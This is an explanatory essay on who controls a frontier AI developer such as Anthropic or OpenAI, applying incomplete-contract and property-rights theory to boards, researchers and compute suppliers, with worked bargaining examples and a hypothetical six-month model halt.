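# Who controls a frontier AI developer whose main assets are people and rented compute

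## What a frontier AI developer owns, employs and rents

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Google. To train a model, a lab runs an enormous amount of computation over text, images and code to produce a long list of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models) can run the model. The lab sells access to the model, which runs on machines in a data centre and answers requests that customers send over the internet.

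A board of directors formally governs a frontier AI developer, as it would a steelmaker. But a steelmaker usually owns its furnaces, while an AI developer rents most of its computers from other companies, and its researchers can resign. This makes it less obvious than usual who decides what the developer does.

### What a lab needs and who holds it

| What the lab needs | Who holds it | How the lab could lose it |
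|---|---|---|
| Weights | The lab | Theft, a leak, or obsolescence as rivals improve |
| Code and research records | The lab | Theft, or obsolescence |
| Data | The lab in part; publishers, customers and others have rights in the rest | A licence ends, or a rights holder sues |
| Brand | The lab | Scandal or a run of poor products |
| Cash | The lab | Spending |
| Customer contracts | The lab, for as long as they run | Customers cancel or do not renew |
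| Researchers | Nobody; the lab employs them | Resignation |
| Chips and data centres | Mostly cloud companies, landlords and investment funds | A lease ends, or the lab stops paying |

The weights are a file that is hard to replace but easy to copy. A lab protects it mainly by keeping it secret, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. To earn anything from the weights, the lab has to run them on chips, which usually belong to someone else. A lab can therefore own its most valuable asset outright and still need a supplier's permission to use it, and that permission has to be renewed whenever the contract expires.

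Ownership of data is more mixed. A lab pays for some of its training material, licenses some, and holds some only because customers let it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions the company's rule of keeping data from customers' use of its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, so that staff can study attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule hurts it with customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

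Contracts also belong to the company, so a departing researcher cannot take them. For example, Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, has agreed with Anthropic to give Claude to 50,000 of its own employees. Customers can end their contracts, though. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after it refused the US military unrestricted use of Claude, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could stop the company. Anthropic also owns its cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found from the company's prospectus, the document a firm must publish before it sells shares to the public, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

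A firm can hire researchers' skill and knowledge, which economists call human capital, but cannot own it. An employment contract that forbids researchers to take files away still cannot make them stay and think hard about the next model.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-center campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment if the proportions of a smaller campus hold. Most companies can't fund that from their own earnings. Even the five biggest spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, will probably invest more in 2026 than their operations bring in, for the first time. Property developers, infrastructure funds and lenders supply the rest of the money. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the result as a separation between those who use compute and those who own it.

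In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) classifies OpenAI and Anthropic as net consumers of compute and six publicly traded companies, including Google, as net suppliers. Google DeepMind therefore belongs to a company with its own data centres.

Labs rent compute under several arrangements, which leave them in different positions. Most commonly, a cloud company owns and operates the building and chips and sells the lab time on them. The supplier may even be a competitor. In May 2026 xAI, a rival lab that is now part of SpaceX, agreed to provide capacity to Anthropic, which had been limiting its subscribers' use at peak hours because it had too few machines (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

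In a second arrangement, the developer leases data centres from a landlord. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will build data centres solely for Anthropic, to Anthropic's specification, and lease them to it for long terms. Funds run by the Australian manager Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC own the venture.

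Anthropic has also begun to buy some equipment directly and run it in leased buildings, partly to depend less on cloud providers, according to a passage of its amended prospectus that Klein quotes. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that the company is discussing a direct lease of up to one gigawatt of data center capacity, also to rely less on cloud companies. When a lab's cloud contract ends, the cloud company can give the same chips to the next customer waiting, whereas a lab that owns its chips can take them with it when a lease ends, though it then needs another site with enough power to run them.

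### Boards, charters and shares

A corporation is a legal person, so the corporation, not its shareholders, owns the weights and the cash and signs the leases. Its charter is the founding document that sets its purpose, the kinds of shares it may issue and who elects its directors. The board of directors has the legal power to manage the company. It appoints a chief executive to make most daily decisions, but it makes the largest decisions itself and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders vote on who sits on the board and on a few big matters such as a merger, but they do not normally give the board orders.

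Directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Courts in Delaware, the state whose law governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, seldom overturn an honest and informed decision merely because it cost money. But directors of an ordinary company are expected to consider the shareholders' long-run interest, and a board that gave up a large profit purely to benefit strangers would struggle to defend that decision in court.

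A public benefit corporation gives directors more legal room to put other interests ahead of profit. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Anthropic's description of the directors' duty doesn't rank any of these interests above another, so directors could argue that they had done their duty whether they withdrew a risky product or kept selling it.

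An ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on the company's value, but a charter can separate the two. Anthropic's Class A shares, which it sold to the public in November 2026, have one vote each. Its Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value but, with narrow legal exceptions, no vote. Their holders are mainly what Anthropic calls strategic business partners. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the Class T shares, which bring it no money but let it elect a majority of the board.

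### Deciding and earning

These share classes show that "control" of a company can mean either deciding what the firm does or taking a share of what it earns. In a family bakery, the same people do both.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, control is not proportional to ownership. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above OpenAI's business, owns 26% of that business but appoints and removes all of its directors. A holder of Class N shares in Anthropic could in principle own a tenth of the company's value and have no say in who runs it.

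A firm can take a large part of a lab's income without owning shares in it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for that quarter. The spending therefore equaled more than half of revenue, and much of it went to firms that, as suppliers, have no right to elect directors. These firms have an interest in what Anthropic does next, but whether they can influence it depends on their contracts and on who has the right to decide about the machines in situations the contracts don't cover, which economists call a residual control right.

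### A six-month halt

An imagined case can show how the claims of directors, staff, investors and suppliers compare. A lab's model brings in more from sales than it costs to run. The directors come to believe that the model is dangerous, on evidence that is good but open to dispute. No law requires them to act, but they vote to withdraw the model from every customer for six months. The chief executive disagrees, as do many of the staff, whose shares will fall in value. The lab still owes rent on its data centres. Who could block or reverse the decision?

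Many parties could influence what a frontier AI developer does. Executives could stall decisions. Whoever elects the directors could replace them, and shareholders could sue. Researchers could leave for a competitor and build something similar there. A supplier could insist on full payment or refuse to renew on the old terms.

The case has the board give the order because it is not always clear who else would. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a safety committee of the Foundation has explicit authority to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer such decisions to the board.

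Withdrawing one model for six months would be very expensive, but a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures suggests that lack of money would not prevent the board from doing it. Revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million imply operating costs of about $17.6 billion in the quarter. If the company sold nothing for six months and cut none of its costs, it would need some $35 billion, a little over a quarter of the cash that Mowshowitz counted. Withdrawing one model would cost less than that, since the others would go on selling. The estimate leaves out customers who would not come back, and it leaves out later years, for which Anthropic had compute commitments of $895.4 billion by the time it amended its prospectus. It could hardly have committed that much without expecting to grow.

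Something close to a halt has already happened. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complied but objected publicly that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness in the safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

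The episode shows that a lab can switch off its leading products within hours and still be in business three weeks later. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the board gave the order. Executives who defied the Commerce Department would have risked prosecution, but those who delayed carrying out a board's order would mostly risk their jobs. Six months is also about ten times as long as the episode lasted, which gives staff, customers and suppliers far more time to make other plans.

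### Two starting views

On one view, the board's legal control gives it little practical power. The directors can give orders, but the people who know how to build the models can easily move to a competitor, and the owners of the computers will rent to whoever pays. Holders of this view point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors.

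*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone resigns. It considers five possible sources of restraint on Anthropic (the company's own safety policy, its customers, its compute partners, the investing public and the Long-Term Benefit Trust) and argues that none is now set up to stop the next model. The argument relies heavily on the compute contracts, since a pause would become a dispute with Anthropic's largest financial partners, who are also among its largest investors. The essay predates the public prospectus and left its conclusion about the trust open to correction. It also concerns the decision to train a new model, which is harder for outsiders to see than the withdrawal of an old one. It grants that the company can still pause, but objects that nobody can force it to.

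The opposing view emphasises what the firm owns. Researchers who leave are not allowed to take the weights, the code or the customer contracts, and a supplier that takes back its chips does not get the model. The firm keeps its trained model and a great deal of cash, which it can use to hire other people and rent other machines. Suppliers would also lose from a split, because a data centre built to one tenant's specification is worth less without that tenant. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) reports a forecast, from a conversation with the analyst Dylan Patel, that the two labs will control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they earn more from it than others do and so can outbid them.

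That forecast applies better to a lab in full operation than to one under a halt. A lab can outbid others because of its sales revenue, and in the test case the board has just stopped sales of a profitable model. The lab could cover the lost revenue with cash for a time, but the withdrawn model would become outdated as competitors released new ones.

The two views match on who holds what but differ on how quickly, and at what price, each side could replace what it lost in a split. The firm would need months to replace the people and machines. The people who left would need months, and a great deal of funding, to train an equally good model without the weights. If they would need much longer than the firm, most of them have reason to stay and argue.

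## Why ownership matters when contracts are incomplete

The time each side would need to replace the other affects what each can demand for staying, even if they never part. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining for decades, mostly using examples such as printing presses, car factories and oil pipelines. They concluded that owning an asset matters most in situations that no contract covers, because the owner decides what happens in them.

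### Firms, markets and hold-up

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate an economy and everyone could work as an independent contractor, buying whatever help they needed. Coase answered that using a market has costs, since a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. Coase also noticed that long-term contracts tend to be vague, because a buyer can't forecast exactly what it will want in several years. The contract therefore sets limits, and the buyer fills in the details later. Economists now call a contract incomplete if it leaves some situations open.

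The gaps become dangerous once one side has spent money that it can't recover elsewhere. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes an owner who installs a printing press for one publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. The rent just covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 for the press itself. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is poor and offer little more than $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting, so up to $2,000 a day is at risk. The press is a specific investment, meaning that it is worth much more inside this relationship than outside it, and the publisher's new demand is an example of hold-up.

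A newspaper that misses a morning loses that day's sales, so if it rents its press, the owner can falsely claim a breakdown and ask for a higher rent. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait and can send the work to other printers, generally don't.

Their best-known case comes from the car industry. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, to encourage Fisher to invest in specialised production capacity. That promise exposed General Motors to overcharging, so the contract also set the price at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew enormously. General Motors came to think the price was far too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.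 It had held 60% of the shares since 1919, but the Fisher brothers seem to have kept complete control throughout. Other economists, including Coase, later disputed that Fisher had exploited the contract, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

A company can end a dispute over machines by merging with their owner, but it can't buy the people it depends on. Klein and colleagues describe a farmer with ripe peaches worth $400,000, who has already spent $300,000 on them and expects to pay $45,000 for picking and $5,000 for transport. A union that controlled all the pickers could demand $390,000. After paying the union and the transport, the farmer would have $5,000 left, which is still better than letting the fruit rot. Because the law forbids slavery, the farmer can't own the pickers and must rely on a contract or the union's concern for its reputation.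 AI models also lose value quickly, so researchers who threatened to leave halfway through a training run would have some of the same leverage.

Klein and colleagues argue that reputation deters cheating most in a growing market, because a firm that cheats loses more future business. By that reasoning, a compute supplier should hesitate to force worse terms on a lab that may want several times as much capacity next year.

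### The right to decide what the contract left out

The hold-up argument did not explain why buying a supplier should help. If General Motors buys Fisher, Fisher's managers become employees, and employees can be just as self-interested as independent suppliers. The argument also did not explain why the whole economy was not one firm if such purchases always helped.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, redefined ownership. They divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner is whoever holds the residual rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells unexpectedly well, and the contract has no clause on a second print run. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. If the printer owns it, the publisher must pay for the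 printer's agreement, whereas a publisher that had bought the press could order the second run itself.

A compute contract can have similar gaps. It may fix the number of chips and the price but leave open whether the lab can have extra capacity after an unexpected success. The owner of the chips then decides, unless the lab pays it to decide otherwise. The lab holds the residual rights over its weights, so it decides who may run the model in circumstances its agreements with customers and partners don't mention.

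Buying an asset takes these rights away from somebody else, which is why one firm doesn't own everything. A printer who no longer owns the press has less to gain from finding better ways to run it. Grossman and Hart therefore expect each asset to belong to the side whose effort matters more.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow the owner's right to one power, keeping other people away from the asset. They use this definition to answer Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who had argued that a boss has no special authority because he can only ask for something and dismiss an employee who refuses, much as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer. Hart and Moore reply that the boss also controls the things the employee works with. A grocery's manager has more reason to please the shop's owner than to please any one customer, because the owner can shut the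 manager out of the shop. A lab has the same power over an engineer whose skills are useful mainly with its own models and code.

The asset can be pure information, like a lab's model weights or a list of insurance policyholders. Grossman and Hart apply their theory to the list and ask whether the agent or the insurer should own it. If the insurer owns it, agents can't take their clients when they leave, so they have less reason to serve them well. If the agent owns it, the insurer has less reason to spend money finding clients, since the agent can move them to a competitor. Grossman and Hart predict that agents will tend to own the list where renewals depend on their service, as in car insurance, and that insurers will own it where customers rarely switch, as in life insurance.

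### How hold-up reduces investment

This example uses invented numbers to show the loss from hold-up. A lab spends *i* million dollars adapting its software to one supplier's chips. If the two then work together, they earn V(*i*) = 20√*i* million dollars, so each extra million spent adds less than the one before. If they part, the lab earns *r*(*i*) from the adapted software and, for simplicity, the supplier earns nothing.

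At the start, the two sides can agree only on who owns the chips. A contract to reimburse the lab for good work would be unenforceable, because neither side could prove in court how well the engineers did, even though the supplier can see it. The lab then spends *i*, which it can't get back. Finally, the two sides bargain over the earnings and split the gain from cooperating equally.

The best investment for the two together maximizes V(*i*) − *i*. They reach it when the last million spent brings in exactly one million. The slope of V is 10/√*i*, which equals 1 when *i* is 100. They would then earn 200, leaving a surplus of 100.

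The lab, however, chooses what is best for itself. It receives what it could earn alone plus half of the gain from cooperating:

*r*(*i*) + ½[V(*i*) − *r*(*i*)] = ½V(*i*) + ½*r*(*i*)

Out of this it has to pay *i*. It therefore stops spending where

½V′(*i*) + ½*r*′(*i*) = 1

In *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Moore derives the same condition for the general case. Moore describes an investor who is thinking about both the joint project and a good outside option.

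Suppose first that the supplier owns the chips and the adapted software is useless on any others, so that *r* is zero. The condition becomes 5/√*i* = 1, and the lab spends only 25 million. Joint earnings are 100 million and the surplus is 75 million. Spending one more million would add almost two million to joint earnings, but the lab's half would not quite cover the extra spending. If the lab spent the ideal 100 million, its half of the 200 million in joint earnings would just repay the cost.

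If the lab owns the chips instead, it can move them to a worse site after a split and earn *r*(*i*) = 10√*i*. The condition becomes 5/√*i* + 2.5/√*i* = 1, so √*i* is 7.5 and the lab spends 56.25. Joint earnings rise to 150 and the surplus to 93.75.

| Case (millions of dollars) | Investment | Joint earnings | Surplus | Lab's part | Supplier's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two together | 100 | 200 | 100 | depends on the deal | depends on the deal |
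| Supplier owns the chips | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Lab owns the chips | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 | 56.25 | 37.50 |

The lab never moves the chips, but it invests more because each million it spends now strengthens its later bargaining position. The change of ownership gains the lab 31.25 and costs the supplier 12.50, so both do better if the lab pays the supplier an extra sum between those two figures at the start. The lab still invests less than 100, because the software would earn less at the other site.

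Only the lab invests in this example. If the supplier also had to put effort into, say, designing the building around the lab's needs, losing ownership of the chips would give it less reason to do so. Which side should own the chips would then depend on whose work added more value.

A generous outside offer doesn't by itself improve investment. If a competitor of the supplier promised the lab a flat 50 million regardless of its spending on adaptation, the lab would get a larger share but would still invest only 25 million, since spending more would not raise the offer. Similarly, a high standing offer from another lab helps a researcher negotiate higher pay but gives them no extra reason to learn this lab's systems.

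The result also depends on how the parties bargain. Moore reports that David de Meza and Ben Lockwood (1998) replaced the equal split of the gain with a rule under which an outside option matters only if it beats what the party would get anyway, and found that the predictions can change radically. In the example, half of V(*i*) is 10√*i*, the same amount the lab could earn alone with its own chips. Under de Meza and Lockwood's rule, owning the chips would therefore not improve the lab's bargaining outcome, and it would invest 25 whether or not it owned them. The general claim that hold-up discourages specific investment is thus better supported than any particular prediction about who should own what.

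### Bargaining among an owner, a research team and a supplier

A lab bargains with its researchers and its compute supplier, and the researchers and supplier may also deal with each other. Hart and Moore model bargaining among several parties with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average value it adds by joining the group, taken over all the orders in which the group could assemble.

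In a hypothetical lab, O legally owns the weights and code, T is the whole research team, and C is the only compute supplier. Together they produce 120. T and C can produce 90 without O by training a new model. O and C can produce 60 without T by selling the existing model and hiring replacements. C produces nothing alone, and any group without C produces nothing because it has no chips.

The three can join in six orders. If O comes first and C second, O adds nothing, C raises the total from 0 to 60, and T raises it to 120. The same method applies to the other orders.

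| Order of joining | O adds | T adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, T, C | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| O, C, T | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| T, O, C | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| T, C, O | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| C, O, T | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, T, O | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 210 | 390 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 20 | 35 | 65 |

The three parties are assumed to agree at once on a division of 20, 35 and 65. The orders in which they join are only a way of averaging over every position a party might be in.

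The legal owner (O) gets the least because the other two can produce 90 without O, only 30 less than all three produce together. Output would fall by 60 if the researchers (T) left, and to zero if the compute supplier (C) withdrew. A second supplier would considerably weaken C's bargaining position. The example treats T as a single party, although real researchers may disagree about whether to leave.

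These shares depend heavily on the figure of 90, which assumes that a team that left without the weights could soon be three-quarters as productive as the whole group. If T and C could produce only 30, the same arithmetic would give O 40, T 25 and C 55. O's share would double although it owns the same assets. The two starting views about the board's power differ largely over this figure.

Transfers of ownership also change the division. With the original numbers, if T owned the weights and code, O would have nothing to contribute, and T and C would get 60 each. If O instead bought the chips, T could do nothing without O, and O would get 90 and T 30. O would gain 70 from the purchase and C would lose 65, so any price between 65 and 70 would suit both, but their joint gain of 5 would come entirely from the researchers' share.

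### Who should own the assets

Hart and Moore find that people invest most productively when two assets that are useless apart have one owner. If one person owned a yacht's hull and another its galley, everyone else aboard would have to bargain with both. Giving the galley to the hull's owner removes one negotiation, and the galley's former owner loses no incentive to invest, because they couldn't use the galley without the hull.

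Weights and chips depend on each other less than the parts of the yacht do, because a lab can change suppliers, though this takes time and engineering work, and a supplier can change customers. A data centre built to one lab's specification, like those Theseus plans for Anthropic, is closer to the yacht example, so Hart and Moore's result gives a stronger reason for common ownership in that case.

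They also find that a person should own an asset if nobody else can make productive use of it without them, even if that person invests nothing. In another yacht example, the chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a tycoon values at 240 and no other customer values at all. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects to get 80, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef can do without the skipper, who is easy to replace. The chef then splits the 240 with the tycoon alone, expects to get 120, and finds the cuisine worth learning. The tycoon must agree in any case, so making anyone else the owner only adds another party to pay.

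Hart and Moore find that if an asset is useful only with the cooperation of more than half of a group, the group should control it by majority vote, and they suggest this as an explanation of partnerships. This would be a reason for researchers to own the labs if the labs' assets depended on them in this way. But a trained model goes on earning money after its makers leave, at least until competitors overtake it. The researchers are closer to being indispensable for the next model, which is not yet an asset that anyone can own.

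If everyone were indispensable, ownership would make no difference, because nobody could do anything without everyone's consent. In the example of O, T and C, only C is indispensable.

These recommendations describe efficient ownership, and Hart and Moore assume that anyone who ought to own an asset can pay for it. But few research teams could buy a frontier lab's weights, and even a rich lab may have to leave the chips with somebody else. Hart and Moore also admit that their results can reverse when people choose which skill to learn as well as how much effort to make. A researcher might choose a skill that is useful at any lab over a more valuable one that is useful only at their current lab, and a different pattern of ownership might then be better.

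### Whether a better contract could replace ownership

Schmitz, an economist at the University of Cologne, describes this approach as modern economic theory's leading explanation of why some transactions take place within firms. Pure theorists have been less receptive, objecting that it never explains why contracts are incomplete.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made the sharpest version of this objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that people who can foresee their payoffs don't need to describe the details beforehand. The lab in the worked example can't describe in advance what good adaptation of its software will look like, but it can predict what the work will earn, since it uses that prediction to decide how much to spend. The two sides can therefore write a contract under which each reports the facts once they are known, with fines and rights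 of challenge that make honesty the best choice. Under the conditions Maskin and Tirole set out, such a contract does as well as one that describes everything, so ownership has no special role.

Suppose the supplier keeps the chips, but the contract gives the lab the right to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer at the end. The supplier earns nothing if it refuses, so it accepts almost any offer. Because the lab keeps nearly all of the 200 million, it invests the ideal 100 million. The lab can pay the supplier between 50 and 75 million at the start for this right, which leaves both at least as well off as when the supplier owned the chips and they bargained without such a contract.

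The main reply is that the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. When the final offer arrives, the supplier can refuse it and propose to talk again. With the chips idle and 200 million dollars to be made, the lab has a strong reason to agree, and the two split the gain as before. A lab that foresees this still invests only 25. Hart and Moore made an argument of this kind in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), showing that if renegotiation is always possible and the future is complex enough, an elaborate contract may do no better than none. They had already suggested in 1990 that people who can threaten not to trade, or to supply something unsuitable, will renegotiate most elaborate contracts.

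Another reply is that reporting schemes of this type can break down if the two sides are even slightly unsure that they have seen the same facts, as Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012. A lab and a supplier could easily disagree about how much a piece of engineering was worth.

Moore concedes that after twenty-five years, economists still have no watertight explanation of why contracts are incomplete, and he calls the problem "the elephant in the room". Moore and Hart have since tried another approach, in which a contract serves as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to, and people who feel cheated do their work grudgingly.

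Maskin and Tirole show that ownership doesn't necessarily matter just because the future is hard to describe. But their contracts require parties who can commit to walking away from a profitable deal, and a lab and a supplier that depend on each other for billions of dollars a year probably can't. Real contracts can still close some of the gaps with options, price formulas and arbitration, so how much residual control rights matter for a particular lab depends on the terms of its contracts.

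### From bargaining shares to decisions about safety

The theory explains how people divide what they produce and how much they invest beforehand, but it explains little about what they will decide to do. In both papers' models, everyone bargains freely once the facts are clear and chooses whatever produces the largest total value, so ownership at that stage changes only who pays whom.

The six-month halt shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that stopping sales would cost the staff, shareholders and suppliers a total of 50, and that the directors would give up the halt for anything over 30. With free bargaining, the halt never happens, whoever has the right to decide. If the directors can order it, the others pay them 40 not to. If the others can prevent it, the directors can't offer enough to change their minds.

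Real directors can't accept that payment, since taking money for themselves to keep a dangerous product on sale would breach their duty of loyalty. A supplier could lawfully offer the company cheaper compute, and the directors could weigh that, but no discount may be enough to persuade a director who believes the model might cause a disaster. Most of the people the model might harm would be members of the public, who take no part in the bargaining. So the formal right to decide should affect a safety decision more than a decision about a second print run, where everyone affected takes part in the bargaining and wants money.

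Moore describes a simpler model by Grossman and Hart that fits this situation better. He suspects that they wrote it first and thinks it may be the better guide for future research. A buyer and a seller agree in advance on a price and on who has control, and they can't renegotiate. If the price is 10, the item is worth 12 to the buyer, and making it costs the seller 20, a buyer in control will insist on delivery, even though the two together lose 8. A seller in control will refuse to deliver. Control therefore determines what happens as well as who gains. By analogy, a board with control can halt a model even if others lose more from the halt than the directors think it is worth, and can keep selling a model even if the harm to outsiders is larger than the profit.

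A party can have a large bargaining share without having the right to give orders. C received more than half of the total in the example, but it cannot release a model that O has withdrawn, because O can keep everyone away from the weights. C can refuse to supply the next model or raise its price, and T can threaten to join C and start again. Such threats affect safety only if the directors believe them and care about the consequences. A board that cares mainly about the lab's future revenue will give way sooner than one that would accept a smaller company, even if both face the same threats and hold the same rights.

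The theory's standard for ownership is efficiency, which can also conflict with a mission. Hart and Moore find that a person who is easy to replace and invests nothing should have no control, provided the parties could divide ownership by lottery if they wished. Outsiders with control take a share of the gains, which discourages the people who do the work. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are roughly this kind of outsider, so on efficiency grounds alone they should have no control. However, this calculation includes only the gains of the parties to the bargain, and the trust exists partly for people outside that bargain. The trustees are also not supposed to use their position to claim a share of the profits.

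The theory also explains little about how orders are passed down inside a firm. Hart and Moore acknowledge that the employer in their model never has to tell anyone what to do, since employees work out what will please the owner and do it. They add that without any nonhuman assets, it would be unclear what a boss had authority over. In Grossman and Hart's example, a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may find the lawyer no more obliging than before. A frontier lab has much more to own than that firm. It has more authority over researchers who need its weights and code to do their best work than over those who could do equally good work elsewhere. Rajan and Zingales (1997), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that access to such resources can give people power even if they don't own them.

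## How people without ownership rights can hold power

A newly hired researcher owns none of a lab's code, and their departure would barely affect the lab. Two years later, the same person may be one of the few who understand how the training system behaves when it goes wrong. The lab still owns the same assets, but it now depends on what the researcher learned by working with them. It gave the researcher what Rajan and Zingales call access, the ability to use or work with a critical resource. Access gives the researcher no new legal right, and they can still withhold only their own work, but that work is now worth more to the lab.

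### Why access can motivate better than ownership

Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise* describes a brokerage that gives a new broker the names of possible clients. If the broker neglects them, the firm passes the names to someone else. If the broker turns them into loyal clients, the firm can no longer easily do without the broker. Access therefore gives power only to people who do the work, whereas owning the client list would give a broker some power either way.

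Ownership can also discourage people from specialising. *El poder en la teoría de la firma* (andrea, 2016) summarises Rajan and Zingales's main example, in which a tanner needs shoemakers and owns the only sewing machine. The tanner may do better to keep the machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shoemaker and the tanner earn 100 together if the shoemaker remains a generalist, and 130 if he specialises in the tanner's leather, which makes him less useful to everyone else. The tanner earns nothing alone, and they split the gain from cooperating equally.

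| | Generalist could earn alone | Generalist's share | Specialist could earn alone | Specialist's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker owns the machine | 80 | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| Shoemaker only has access to it | 10 | 55 | 0 | 65 |

A shoemaker who owns the machine stays a generalist, because he would lose too many other customers by specialising. A shoemaker who only has access to the machine has few other customers to lose, so he specialises if learning costs him less than 10. In Hart and Moore's theory, giving people an asset never weakens their reason to invest, but Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, list several later models in which it can.

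The tanner also has to decide how many shoemakers to admit. If they would all do the same job, the tanner should admit only one, because competition would leave each with little reward for learning it. If one makes laced shoes and another makes slip-ons, admitting both can increase their total effort. But if one sews soles and the other sews uppers, each can demand a large share of the earnings by threatening to stop the whole business. A lab faces the same risk from its data, training and testing teams if they can't work without one another.

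Rajan and Zingales also find that if everyone involved in production has to specialise, an outsider may be the best owner. This weakens Hart and Moore's efficiency argument against giving control to disinterested trustees.

### Easier finance and the owners of machines

Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, argue that owners of physical assets have lost power because money has become easier to raise. A division's managers once depended on the parent company's plant. Now managers who can get funding from outside investors can buy similar plant and leave. Rajan and Zingales cite Amar Bhidé's finding that 71% of the firms on a list of young, fast-growing American companies had founders who exploited an opportunity from their previous job.

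This argument works best for equipment that anyone with money can replace quickly. Data centres cost so much that a team leaving a frontier lab needs either investors who will pay for compute as well as salaries, or an employer that already has compute.

### Saatchi & Saatchi

Rajan and Zingales's best-known case is Saatchi & Saatchi, a British advertising agency that owned little except its name and contracts. Maurice and Charles Saatchi founded it in 1970 and made it the largest in the world, mostly through mergers. It then bought consulting firms and other businesses at high prices and was deep in debt when a recession began. The Independent reported that by December 1994 its shares had lost 97% of their value since 1987.

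That year, American fund managers led by David Herro of the Chicago firm Harris Associates objected to a share-option plan for Maurice Saatchi, the chairman, that could have been worth about $7.5 million. Herro's firm held less than 10% of the shares, but the group held about 30%. Zingales (2000) writes in *In Search of New Foundations* that shareholders voted the plan down at a general meeting. But in a letter to staff, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits*, Saatchi wrote that there had been no shareholder vote and that the investors had forced the directors to act by threatening to call an extraordinary meeting.

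On 16 December the board removed Saatchi as chairman. It offered him a lesser post and gave him until 3 January to accept. The Media Leader's *Saatchi Forced Out By Shareholders* called part of the offer "honorific." Saatchi refused and started a rival agency. Three senior executives resigned and joined him. One departing executive wrote, "I am not leaving the company. The company has left me." The three who joined Saatchi were Jeremy Sinclair, the acting chairman and creative director; Bill Muirhead, who ran North America; and David Kershaw, who ran the British business.

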